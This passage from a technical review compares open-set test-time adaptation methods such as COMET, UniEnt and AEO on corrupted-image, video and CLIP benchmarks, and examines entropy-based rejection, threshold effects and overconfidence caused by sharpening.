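The DomainNet experiments also include clip art, which gives twelve domain pairs. COMET and OWTTT were run again with batches of 64, and the results below are averages over six runs.

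| Method | DomainNet, partial-set | DomainNet, open-set | DomainNet, open-partial-set | VisDA-C, partial-set | VisDA-C, open-set | VisDA-C, open-partial-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 26.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 17.1 | 31.7 | 26.9 |
| OWTTT | 24.5 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 28.1 | 56.7 | 46.8 |
| COMET-P | 36.2 | 49.3 | 50.5 | 32.1 | 50.9 | 42.9 |
| COMET-F | 34.5 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 31.7 | 49.0 | 42.0 |
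| Mixture-based method | 37.4 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 41.2 | 59.9 | 60.3 |

On DomainNet, the mixture-based method and COMET-P are nearly level. On VisDA-C, the mixture-based method leads by 9 to 17 points. Part of that lead arises because COMET scored 1.3 to 3.8 points lower on VisDA-C than in its own paper. COMET had performed well with small batches on DomainNet, so a setting other than batch size, such as the learning rate, may be responsible. Against COMET's original scores, the mixture-based method still leads by 13.6 points in the open-partial-set test.

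The mixture-based method also scored higher than COMET-P when the network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its scores in the three VisDA-C tests were 38.8%, 56.4% and 57.0%, compared with 36.7%, 40.6% and 38.8% for COMET-P.

The third dataset, Office-Home, contains 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles. Each style is small, so Schlachter and colleagues trained on one and combined the other three into a single test set. Averaged over the four training styles, the mixture-based method raised partial-set accuracy from 38.2% to 46.2%, the open-set H-score from 57.2% to 59.9%, and the open-partial-set H-score from 63.2% to 66.7%. COMET-P reached 44.2%, 58.9% and 67.0%, so neither method led on all three. When the training style was art, the mixture-based method scored below the source model in both tests with new classes, by 1.7 and 1.1 points.

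These scores include the predictions each method makes before it has had much chance to adapt. Offline methods avoid such early predictions. In the open-partial-set tests, Schlachter and colleagues put the offline advantage at about 5 points on DomainNet and 15 on VisDA-C. They attribute it to the early predictions and to the offline methods' access to all the data at once.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the divergence loss. The mixture-based method also differs from COMET in its flagging rule, its rejection score and the weight of its second loss, and any of these differences could explain its lead on VisDA-C. The experiment that put COMET's entropy loss into the mixture-based method doesn't isolate the effect either, because the two losses differ so much in scale.

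The rejection threshold is another possible explanation. COMET uses a fixed threshold, while the mixture-based method averages its two flagging thresholds, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the early scores. If the scores are spread roughly symmetrically, this average is near their median, so the method initially rejects about half of all inputs, regardless of how many are unknown.

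The class splits happen to suit a threshold near the median. New classes make up 6 of the 12 test classes in VisDA-C's open-set test and 3 of 9 in its open-partial-set test. On DomainNet, the respective shares are 42% and 49%. In a stream with few unknown inputs, such a threshold would reject many known ones, at least until adaptation moved their scores. The method's score of 41.2% in VisDA-C's partial-set test, which has no unknown inputs, suggests this problem is manageable, though the score is still low in absolute terms.

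### GMM-COMET on sequences of domains

In practice, the domain may change more than once. For GMM-COMET, Schlachter and Yang trained a model on one DomainNet style and then ran it on the other three in turn, without resetting it. They did the same with CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, using 15 types of image damage at the highest severity. The set of classes stayed the same within each sequence. They scored each domain separately and averaged the results, so every domain counted equally.

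The DomainNet rows below are averages over the four training styles.

| Test | Source model | COMET-P | COMET-F | Mixture-based method | GMM-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, partial-set | 26.3 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 37.9 |
| DomainNet, open-set | 43.6 | 49.3 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| DomainNet, open-partial-set | 45.1 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C, partial-set | 19.1 | 23.8 | 22.8 | 31.8 | 38.4 |
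| CIFAR-100-C, open-set | 35.1 | 38.5 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C, open-partial-set | 35.0 | 38.6 | 37.4 | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, partial-set | 46.2 | 51.2 | 47.4 | 36.3 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C, open-set | 46.5 | 45.0 | 44.6 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, open-partial-set | 46.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 47.2 |

GMM-COMET is the only method that beats the source model in every setting, which Schlachter and Yang present as its main advantage. But the two versions of COMET and the mixture-based method each failed in just one of the 18 settings, counting the four DomainNet styles separately. Both versions of COMET fell below the source model in CIFAR-10-C's open-set test, and the mixture-based method lost ten points in the partial-set test. In the open-partial-set test, GMM-COMET scored only 47.2% against the source model's 46.8%, while all three older methods scored above 51%.

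GMM-COMET's largest gains were in the partial-set tests on the CIFAR data, where it doubled the source model's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C and beat the mixture-based method by 24 points on CIFAR-10-C. When new classes were present, it had little or no lead over the mixture-based method. On DomainNet, COMET-P had slightly higher average H-scores than GMM-COMET, but it relies on information from the original training data that GMM-COMET does not use.

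The three-domain sequences did not visibly hurt COMET's performance. They cover the same twelve pairs of DomainNet styles as the single-shift tests, and COMET-P's averages are almost identical in both. Three domains may be too few for errors to build up.

The paper's table of class splits seems to swap the two CIFAR datasets. It lists 60 shared and 40 new classes for the open-set test on CIFAR-10-C, which has only ten classes, and 6 shared and 4 new classes for CIFAR-100-C. The error seems to be only in the table, since a model can't be tested on classes that its dataset lacks.

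The ablations of GMM-COMET cover the drift losses, the mean teacher and the averaging of the student's and teacher's predictions, but none of them removes the entropy loss. The results therefore show that a method that uses the entropy loss can work, but not how much the loss contributes.

### Whether the classifier's entropy became a better signal

The entropy loss is supposed to make high entropy a reliable sign of an unknown input. The H-scores test this only indirectly, and barely test it for two of the three methods.

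The mixture-based method and GMM-COMET both reject inputs using a score computed in feature space. They use the classifier's output to assign classes to the inputs they accept, but they don't directly use its entropy to decide which inputs to reject. Either method can therefore achieve a good H-score even if the classifier's entropy remains a poor guide to which inputs are unknown.

The source model rejects inputs by classifier entropy, so the gains of the two mixture-based methods over it reflect both adaptation and a different rejection rule. A baseline that fits a mixture to the features of an unadapted model and uses it to reject inputs would separate the two effects, but neither set of results includes one.

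The classifier's entropy did worse than the likelihood entropy when Schlachter and colleagues compared them on VisDA-C. The comparison changed the flags as well as the rejection rule, but it suggests that the divergence loss had not made the classifier's entropy as useful as the mixture's score.

Comparing COMET with the source model is a fairer test, because both reject inputs whose classifier entropy exceeds 0.5. But an H-score at a fixed threshold can rise even if the model gets no better at separating known from unknown classes. Suppose the source model gives every dog, a known class, a normalised entropy of 0.6 and every zebra, an unknown class, 0.8. It rejects them all, so its H-score is zero. If adaptation lowers every entropy by a quarter, the dogs fall to 0.45 and the zebras to 0.6. The model now accepts every dog and rejects every zebra, and if it labels the dogs correctly, its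 H-score is 100%. The AUROC is 100% both before and after adaptation, because every dog has lower entropy than every zebra in both cases.

COMET's gains could partly reflect a shift of this kind, because a change of domain tends to raise the entropy of known inputs. Schlachter and Yang found that COMET's H-score changed little as they moved the rejection threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, so the result doesn't depend on one particular threshold. But the H-score is always flat near the best threshold, because raising the threshold accepts more known inputs and more unknown ones, and the two effects roughly cancel. Comparing AUROC before and after adaptation would answer the question directly, but the COMET paper doesn't report it.

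Results were more encouraging in the simulation with perfect flags, which also rejected inputs using a classifier-entropy threshold of 0.5. COMET's loss reached an H-score of 75.2% in the open-set test. By the formula above, the model must have rejected at least 60% of the unknown images and correctly labelled at least 60% of the known ones. Classifier entropy can therefore become a fairly useful signal when the flags are right.

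None of the Stuttgart group's four papers shows how the classifier's entropies are distributed before and after adaptation. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* does plot the classifier's entropy for known and unknown inputs, batch by batch, with and without adaptation. Its method, AEO, uses a related loss on video and sound. For an input with normalised entropy $I$, the main term is

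$$L = -I \cdot \tanh(\beta (I - \alpha))$$

where $\alpha$ is an entropy threshold and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight changes around it. The tanh factor is negative below the threshold and positive above it, so the loss sharpens predictions with low entropy and flattens those with high entropy. Near the threshold the factor is close to zero, and the input has little effect.

The tests used recordings of eight actions, such as cutting and pouring, in three kitchens. A model trained in one kitchen had to recognise the same actions in another and reject clips of unknown actions. Before adaptation, the entropies of known and unknown clips overlapped considerably. Tent, which lowers the entropy of every input, narrowed the gap between the two groups. AEO widened it during adaptation, and the top softmax probabilities showed the same pattern.

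With the top softmax probability as the score, average AUROC over six pairs of kitchens rose from 65.9% to 85.6%, and FPR95 fell from 79.1% to 48.7%. Accuracy on known actions stayed at about 50%. In a second set of tests, with actions performed by people, animals and cartoon figures, entropy gave an AUROC of 73.5%, compared with 72.5% for the top probability.

AEO's ablation also comes closer than COMET's to isolating the entropy loss. AEO has a second component, which makes the predictions from video and sound agree on inputs treated as known and differ on inputs treated as unknown. Without this component, AEO still reached an AUROC of 84.9% in the kitchen tests, compared with 78.3% for UniEnt, the method of Gao and colleagues.

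However, the kitchen tests are probably easier than the Stuttgart benchmarks, because the unknown clips came from the dataset of people, animals and cartoon figures and so differed from the kitchen recordings in setting and style as well as in the action. Schlachter and Yang had criticised tests of this kind in the COMET paper, because the unknown classes in the usual open-set test come from the same dataset as the known ones and look much like them. The model may have learned to be uncertain about anything filmed outside a kitchen, which would not help it reject an unfamiliar action filmed inside one.

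## Results on corrupted images mixed with unknown ones

A more common test than the Stuttgart benchmarks keeps every known class, adds unknown images from a second dataset, and applies the same artificial corruption to both sets of images. Gao and colleagues used it to evaluate UniEnt in 2024, and three other groups have since run UniEnt on versions of it.

### How the test works

The known images come from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, Tiny-ImageNet-C (a 200-class reduction of ImageNet) or ImageNet-C. Each collection has 15 types of corruption, applied at the highest severity. The unknown images are house numbers in the CIFAR tests and ImageNet-O objects in the other two. They are corrupted in the same ways as the known images, so a model can't tell the two groups apart by image quality.

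The model trains on clean images and then adapts online to corrupted ones, in batches where half the images are from known classes and half are unknown. It keeps its updates when the type of corruption changes.

Accuracy here means the share of known images whose top class is correct, even if a rejection threshold would reject some of them. The Stuttgart group's H-scores are stricter, because they count every rejected known image as an error. Gao and colleagues also calculated AUROC from the energy score instead of entropy. On CIFAR-100-C, the choice of score mattered for Tent but made little difference for UniEnt.

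### UniEnt's original results

Each cell gives accuracy and then AUROC, in percent. "New statistics" is a model that recomputes its normalisation statistics from each batch, as Tent does, but does not update any parameters. UniEnt and UniEnt+ replace the loss in Tent.

| Known images | Source model | New statistics | Tent | UniEnt | UniEnt+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 81.7 / 77.9 | 84.2 / 80.4 | 79.4 / 65.4 | 84.3 / 92.3 | 84.0 / 93.2 |
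| CIFAR-100-C | 53.3 / 60.6 | 57.2 / 72.5 | 54.7 / 65.0 | 59.1 / 89.3 | 58.6 / 91.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 22.3 / 53.8 | 37.0 / 61.1 | 29.0 / 49.8 | 37.2 / 63.9 | 37.3 / 63.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 28.2 / 49.6 | 43.6 / 55.9 | 45.8 / 51.3 | 47.5 / 56.3 | 46.9 / 55.9 |

UniEnt beats Tent on both measures in every row. On CIFAR-100-C, it raises accuracy from 54.7% to 59.1% and AUROC from 65.0% to 89.3%, and lowers FPR95 from 94.8% to 51.1%. On ImageNet-C, it raises AUROC only from 51.3% to 56.3%. FPR95 stays near 95%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images also accepts nearly all the unknown ones.

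Tent is a weak baseline, though, because sharpening predictions on unknown images harms it. Compared with the model with new statistics, a better baseline, UniEnt gains 12 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10-C and 17 on CIFAR-100-C, where the unknown images are house numbers. With ImageNet-O objects as the unknown images, it gains only about 3 points on Tiny-ImageNet-C and less than half a point on ImageNet-C. FPR95 on ImageNet-C is slightly worse than with new statistics alone, at 95.2% against 93.4%.

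Gao and colleagues ran an ablation to measure how much of the gain came from flattening. On CIFAR-100-C, sharpening predictions only on inputs flagged as known raised Tent's AUROC from 65.0% to 86.1%, and flattening added another 3 points. On CIFAR-10-C, the same sharpening raised AUROC from 65.4% to 81.8%, and flattening raised it further to 92.3%.

When UniEnt extended EATA, which already skips uncertain inputs, filtering did not improve AUROC on either dataset, but flattening raised it by 14 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5 on CIFAR-100-C. Much of UniEnt's advantage over Tent thus comes from no longer sharpening predictions on unknown images, but flattening also has a clear effect.

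### Reruns and other networks

Zhao and colleagues reran these tests in 2026 with UniEnt's official code and got scores almost identical to the originals. This confirms that the code produces the published numbers, but it is not an independent test of the method.

Hu and colleagues ran UniEnt with batches of 100 instead of 200 and obtained AUROCs of 92.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 88.1% on CIFAR-100-C, close to the original figures. Their own method, UAPA, keeps UniEnt's entropy terms but changes how it flags unknown inputs and adds a contrastive loss. UAPA reached 93.3% and 89.6% without the contrastive loss, and 96.2% and 93.3% with it. Tent scored 67.8% and 59.4% in the same tests. The entropy terms and the flags therefore account for most of the gain over Tent, unlike in COMET, where most of the gain came from the contrastive loss.

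Results with vision transformers are less favourable. On ImageNet-C, Gao and colleagues found that a transformer had a higher AUROC with UniEnt than with Tent (67.1% against 59.5%) but a lower accuracy (58.8% against 62.9%). Adding UniEnt to EATA lowered accuracy by 6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, Hu and colleagues found that a transformer did worse with UniEnt than with Tent on both measures, with an accuracy of 24.2% against 26.5% and an AUROC of 46.9% against 52.7%. The source model's AUROC was 48.5%, so detection was slightly worse with UniEnt than with no adaptation.

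### An independent benchmark

Li and Shelhamer compared UniEnt with other methods in 2026 but did not propose a competing loss of the same kind. They started with CIFAR-10-C and corrupted images of house numbers, and reset the model whenever the type of corruption changed.

Three of the compared methods filter inputs but never flatten predictions. SAR skips uncertain inputs and those with unstable gradients. OSTTA skips inputs on which the adapted model is less confident than the original. SoTTA learns only from a memory of confident predictions.

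| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7 | 77.9 | 79.5 |
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.0 | 82.7 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 80.9 | 75.2 |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 74.5 | 79.9 |
| SoTTA | 86.3 | 68.1 | 88.8 |
| UniEnt | 84.6 | 87.2 | 61.3 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.5 | 87.4 | 60.7 |

All the adapted models have similar accuracy, but UniEnt and UniEnt+ are clearly the best at detecting unknown images. Tent and SoTTA are worse at this than the source model.

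UniEnt's AUROC is still 5 points lower than in the original paper. The source models' scores in the two papers agree to within 0.01 points, so the starting network was probably the same. Resetting the model is one likely reason for the gap, because it leaves UniEnt only one type of damage to learn from each time. Tent, which gets worse over long runs, did better here than in the original test.

### What a single threshold can achieve

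A deployed model needs a single entropy threshold for accepting known images and rejecting unknown ones. Li and Shelhamer looked for the threshold that maximizes the average of two figures: the share of known images the model accepts and labels correctly, and the share of unknown images it rejects.

| Method | Known images labelled correctly, no rejection | Known images accepted and labelled correctly | Unknown images rejected | Average of last two |
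|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.2 | 59.8 | 65.0 |
| SAR | 85.5 | 66.1 | 78.5 | 72.3 |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 69.4 | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| UniEnt | 84.7 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 77.4 |
| UniEnt+ | 84.5 | 64.9 | 90.1 | 77.5 |

At its best threshold, UniEnt rejects 89.5% of the unknown images, but accuracy on the known ones falls from 84.7% to 65.2% because the threshold also rejects nearly a quarter of the known images that the model would have labelled correctly. UniEnt's H-score is about 75%, compared with about 65% for Tent.

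Li and Shelhamer also found that the best threshold for UniEnt is surprisingly strict, at a normalised entropy of about 0.1. Above that, the model loses rejections of unknown images faster than it gains correct labels. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, 0.1 corresponds to a top probability of about 0.965. Flattening therefore separates the two groups without making predictions on unknown images close to uniform. A threshold of 0.5, as in COMET, would accept many more of the unknown images.

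Choosing the threshold requires labelled examples. Li and Shelhamer tuned it on the test images and again on images with four other types of corruption, and got the same thresholds both times. A developer could therefore choose one in advance, given labelled known images and some unknown ones with similar corruption.

They also tried rejecting images with UniEnt's own flags. The model then labelled 68.5% of the known images correctly and rejected 77.0% of the unknown ones, an average of 72.8%. Rejecting images by the adapted model's entropy raised the average to 77.4%, so entropy separated the images better than the flags used to train the model. Part of this difference may come from the threshold, which was tuned for entropy but fixed for the flags. But the difference would also fit the majority rule for wrong flags, under which scattered errors slow the learning without reversing it.

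### Unknown classes that resemble the known ones

House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Li and Shelhamer repeated the test with CIFAR-100-C as the unknown set. CIFAR-100-C contains other animals and objects in the same photographic style.

UniEnt's AUROC fell from 87.2% to 81.5%, while Tent's rose from 70.0% to 77.0% and SAR's barely changed, at 80.3%. UniEnt's FPR95 was 79.4%, worse than the source model's 77.2% and Tent's 75.1%. At the best entropy threshold, UniEnt's average of known and unknown accuracy was 74.5%, against 72.8% for SAR and 69.2% for Tent. UniEnt's flattening still beat SAR's careful filtering, but its lead shrank from 5 points to less than 2.

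Hu and colleagues made the test harder by splitting the CIFAR classes, with four known classes for every unknown one. UniEnt reached an AUROC of 62.2%, compared with 61.2% for Tent and 62.1% for a model that updated its normalisation statistics without learning. Its FPR95 was lower, at 86.7% compared with 94.8% for Tent. These differences are much smaller than those in the house-number tests, which suggests that the headline gains depend heavily on how unusual the unknown images look.

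### ImageNet and varying shares of unknown images

Li and Shelhamer adapted the model on ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O through all 15 types of corruption without resetting it, and varied the share of unknown images in each batch. Each cell again gives accuracy followed by AUROC.

| Method | 25% unknown | 50% unknown | 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.2 / 43.5 | 18.2 / 43.5 | 18.2 / 43.5 |
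| Tent | 7.2 / 45.2 | 5.6 / 42.7 | 4.0 / 39.2 |
| OSTTA | 40.1 / 43.8 | 38.3 / 43.0 | 35.0 / 41.9 |
| UniEnt | 36.7 / 47.2 | 35.5 / 50.1 | 32.4 / 53.6 |
| UniEnt+ | 37.5 / 46.0 | 36.6 / 47.1 | 34.5 / 48.1 |

UniEnt roughly doubles the source model's accuracy, but its detection of unknown images is close to chance, with an FPR95 between 92.6% and 96.9%. OSTTA has higher accuracy than UniEnt at every share of unknown images, but lower AUROC. Tent's accuracy fell below 10%, whereas Gao and colleagues had measured 45.8% with a network that was more robust to begin with. UniEnt's lead over Tent in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that flattening helps.

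The AUROCs are low partly because the unknown images come from ImageNet-O. That dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 confidently mistook for ImageNet classes, and both groups tested a ResNet-50.

As the share of unknown images grows, UniEnt's AUROC rises from 47.2% to 53.6% and its FPR95 falls. Li and Shelhamer write that accuracy and all the detection measures get worse, which is true of Tent but not of UniEnt. UniEnt likely improves because its filter always divides the images into two groups, so when only a quarter of the images are unknown, more of those it flags as unknown may be known.

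In the extreme case, the stream contains no unknown images, so every unknown flag is wrong. Zhao and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy.

| Known images | Tent | UniEnt | UniEnt+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 85.9 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 62.9 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 33.1 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 45.9 | 44.5 | 40.0 |

UniEnt usually loses 1 to 3 points, which is modest given that all the flattening is misplaced. The soft weights in UniEnt+ were meant to limit the damage from doubtful flags, but UniEnt+ lost 6 points on ImageNet-C.

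Unknown images may also arrive in bursts. When Li and Shelhamer placed one, two or three batches of only unknown images between batches of known ones, UniEnt's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 35.7% to 32.5%, and its AUROC stayed at about 50%.

Small batches were a bigger problem, because both the normalisation statistics and the filter need enough images. Gao and colleagues measured the effect with the open-set classification rate, which is the share of known images accepted and labelled correctly, averaged over every possible share of unknown images accepted. On CIFAR-100-C, UniEnt scored 55.2% with batches of 64 but 31.5% with batches of 8, below the source model's 39.9%.

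### When the known images look stranger than the unknown ones

In most of these tests, the known and unknown images are corrupted in the same way. Li and Shelhamer also paired ImageNet-O with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and toys of 200 ImageNet classes. UniEnt had an AUROC of 39.2% and an FPR95 of 99.2%. AUROC was 43.0% for UniEnt+ and 51.4% for Tent. SoTTA, which does not flatten predictions on any inputs, reached 78.0% with nearly the same accuracy as UniEnt.

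An AUROC of 39.2% means that UniEnt usually ranked a known image as more likely to be unknown than an unknown one. UniEnt's filter could explain this. It flags an image as unknown if the source model's features for it match no class well, and a painted dog may match "dog" less closely than a photograph of an unfamiliar object matches some other class. The loss would then flatten predictions on the paintings and sharpen those on the unknown photographs. This explanation is a guess, because Li and Shelhamer did not measure the flags in this test, but the majority rule does predict a reversed ranking when most flags are wrong.

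### Raising the weight of the flattening term

In UniEnt, $\lambda_1$ weights the flattening term and $\lambda_2$ weights the term that rewards varied predictions across a batch. Gao and colleagues varied each weight on CIFAR-100-C while keeping the other at 0.2. Each cell gives accuracy and then AUROC for UniEnt with Tent. The result without flattening comes from their ablation.

| Weight | Varying $\lambda_1$ (flattening) | Varying $\lambda_2$ (variety) |
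|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3 / 86.1 | not tested |
| 0.1 | 59.1 / 89.1 | 59.4 / 87.0 |
| 0.2 | 59.1 / 89.3 | 59.1 / 89.3 |
| 0.5 | 58.9 / 89.6 | 58.1 / 92.9 |
| 1.0 | 58.8 / 90.0 | 56.6 / 94.5 |

More flattening improves detection and lowers accuracy, but most of the improvement comes from including the flattening term at all. Raising its weight tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, increases AUROC by less than a point and lowers accuracy by a third of a point. When Zhao and colleagues increased the weight gradually from zero to its usual value, AUROC also rose and accuracy fell for both UniEnt and UniEnt+.

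This loss of accuracy is separate from the one caused by a rejection threshold, because here the model's top class changes. Training could raise an image's entropy without changing its top class by shrinking all its logits by the same factor. But each UniEnt update affects all images, so flattening the predictions for a group of house numbers can reorder the logits for a blurred image of a dog. If the dog is flagged as unknown, the loss also directly lowers the logit of its correct class.

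The variety term has a stronger effect than the flattening term. As $\lambda_2$ rises from 0.1 to 1, AUROC increases by 7.5 points and FPR95 falls from 60.3% to 25.3%, but accuracy drops by almost 3 points. The term guards against collapse and also rewards flat predictions. If the model labels many house numbers as the same few classes, it can even out the batch average by making those predictions less certain. This effect doesn't depend on flagging inputs as unknown, which may be why the term works so well for detection. Some of UniEnt's success in these tests may therefore come from a term that COMET's loss doesn't have.

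### Street scenes, video and sound

Zhao and colleagues also tried UniEnt on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network learned from clear-weather images and then adapted to 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow. They treated pixels without a class label as unknown and used each pixel's entropy to decide whether to flag it. The score is the mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones.

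| Condition | Tent | UniEnt | UniEnt+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 69.17 | 69.13 | 69.15 |
| Night | 40.70 | 40.60 | 40.64 |
| Rain | 58.68 | 58.68 | 58.59 |
| Snow | 57.16 | 57.02 | 56.99 |

The drops are small, at most 0.17 points. But this score covers only the known classes, so the experiment measures the harm from flattening but not its benefit.

The kitchen tests of AEO, the method for video and sound, used clips of people, animals and cartoon figures as the unknown set. Zhao and colleagues swapped the two sets, so the model had to recognise the actions in those clips and reject the kitchen clips. Each table cell gives accuracy, then AUROC.

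| Training to test | Source model | Tent | UniEnt | AEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People to animals | 57.3 / 45.9 | 57.5 / 65.6 | 60.2 / 64.0 | 59.9 / 75.1 |
| People to cartoons | 38.8 / 22.5 | 41.6 / 47.3 | 41.0 / 31.9 | 44.2 / 60.3 |
| Cartoons to animals | 67.9 / 70.8 | 66.8 / 63.6 | 67.6 / 79.3 | 65.9 / 74.7 |
| Cartoons to people | 61.4 / 67.7 | 62.9 / 65.2 | 66.3 / 76.1 | 64.2 / 79.4 |

AEO has the best AUROC in three of the four tests, and UniEnt has the best in the other. Averaged over all four, AUROC is 72% for AEO and 63% for UniEnt, and their average accuracy is nearly equal.

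The move from people to cartoons is the most surprising result. The source model's AUROC was 22.5%, so it was usually more confident about the unknown kitchen clips than about the known actions. AEO raised AUROC to 60.3%, even though a method that flags inputs by their entropy should start with mostly wrong flags and make matters worse. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* also includes a comparison of video and sound and a variety term like UniEnt's, and these may have helped.

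### Vision-language models

Researchers have also tried the loss on vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. The developer can choose any list of classes, but CLIP always assigns the image to one of them.

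In *CLIPTTA*, Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025) ran UniEnt on CLIP with ordinary ImageNet photographs as known images and photographs of places as unknown ones. They put 128 of each in every batch and updated the image network's normalisation layers ten times per batch.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 66.7 | 90.1 | 43.8 |
| Tent | 12.4 | 49.9 | 89.4 |
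| UniEnt | 65.2 | 95.4 | 17.1 |
| CLIPTTA with its own rejection loss | 67.6 | 97.7 | 9.7 |

UniEnt more than halved FPR95 but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while Tent collapsed. Lafon and colleagues argue that entropy losses suit CLIP poorly because CLIP learned by matching images with captions across whole batches, whereas entropy is computed separately for each prediction. Their own loss, which compares each image with the predicted captions of the whole batch, improved both accuracy and detection.

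Sreenivas and Biswas (2024), in *Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models*, adapted UniEnt to a stream in which images arrive one at a time. With corrupted ImageNet images as the known set and handwritten digits as the unknown set, UniEnt raised CLIP's AUROC from 93.4% to 94.2% and lowered its FPR95 from 55.5% to 47.0%. The H-score hardly changed (41.5% against 41.4%). With house numbers as the unknown set, AUROC rose from 85.9% to 87.6%. On the same two tests with MaPLe, a version of CLIP with learned prompts, UniEnt changed AUROC by less than 0.2 points.

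MaPLe appears to be an exception when artistic images are the known set and house numbers the unknown one, as its AUROC drops from 92.7% to 90.1%. However, all three figures for UniEnt in that test are identical to those for handwritten digits, so this is probably a copying error.

ROSITA, the method Sreenivas and Biswas propose, achieved far larger gains in the same setting. It stores features from reliably flagged images and contrasts each new image with its nearest stored neighbours. On damaged ImageNet images mixed with handwritten digits, it reached an AUROC of 99.5% and an FPR95 of 4.1%.

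## Overconfidence caused by sharpening, and losses meant to avoid it

Sharpening lowers the entropy of a prediction whether or not the predicted class is right. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does so mainly by making feature vectors longer, which raises confidence on both known and unknown inputs. Their method, ROSETTA, drops the flattening term and controls the direction and length of the features instead.

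### How longer features raise confidence

Without bias terms, the logit for class $c$ is a product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$l_c = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert F(x) \rVert \cos\theta_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the class's weight vector in the last layer, $F(x)$ is the input's feature vector, and $\theta_c$ is the angle between them. Tent and UniEnt keep the weight vectors fixed, so they can lower entropy only by turning the features towards a class or by lengthening them. Lengthening multiplies all the logits by the same factor. That can't change which class comes first, but it always lowers the entropy unless the logits are all equal. If the logits are $s\,m_c$, where $s$ is the feature length, then

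$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s \, \mathrm{Var}_p(m)$$

where the variance is taken over the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A variance is never negative, so entropy never rises with length.

Suppose all four weight vectors have length 1. A dog's feature vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the "dog" weight vector and 0.2 with each of the other three. A zebra's has a cosine of 0.5 with the "horse" weight vector and 0.2 with each of the others. The feature length doubles with each row of the table, which doubles every logit.

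| Feature length | Dog: probability of "dog" | Dog: normalised entropy | Zebra: probability of "horse" | Zebra: normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | below 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.04 |

An entropy threshold of 0.5 accepts the dog and rejects the zebra at length 5. It accepts both at length 10, although neither input is closer in direction to its predicted class.

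Sharpening only the inputs flagged as known spreads the growth to other inputs too, because all inputs share the same weights. In the WideResNet that Zhao and colleagues tested, a normalisation layer, a ReLU and an averaging step come before the classifier. Doubling the normalisation layer's scales and shifts doubles the feature vector of every input, known or unknown.

Zhao and colleagues tracked feature lengths on CIFAR-10-C mixed with corrupted house numbers (SVHN-C). Without adaptation, the lengths stayed stable across the 15 types of corruption. When the network sharpened its predictions on inputs flagged as known, the lengths rose progressively for all inputs. The measurements do not show how much of the fall in entropy came from changes in length and how much from changes in angle.

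Uniform growth explains why a fixed threshold stops working and why the model's confidence drifts away from its accuracy, but it does not explain Tent's drop in AUROC. In the table, the zebra has a higher entropy than the dog at every length, so the AUROC is the same in each row. The drop must therefore have another cause, such as unknown features growing faster than known ones or turning towards a class.

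COMET also trains the classifier, so its weight vectors can grow along with the features. The divergence loss, whose sharpening term is unbounded, encourages this growth more than entropy does once predictions are confident.

### Confidence on wrong answers about known classes

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

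$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b) \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$.

Ordinary training already encourages overconfidence. Neo, Winkler and Chen (2024) point out in *MaxEnt Loss* that the classification loss stays above zero even when the model classifies every training example correctly, so the model can keep lowering it by becoming more confident. They tried losses that reward higher entropy during training. On CIFAR-10-C, one version reduced the ECE from 14.5% to 8.7%, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 77.1%.

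Training on pseudo-labels adds to the overconfidence. In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) studied three semi-supervised methods that take a pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and train the model to predict it on a heavily altered copy. For more than 80% of the unlabelled images in use, the model soon predicted the same top class on both copies. The loss on such an image is the min-entropy, $-\log \max_k p_k$, and minimizing it raises the probability of the class that is already most likely.

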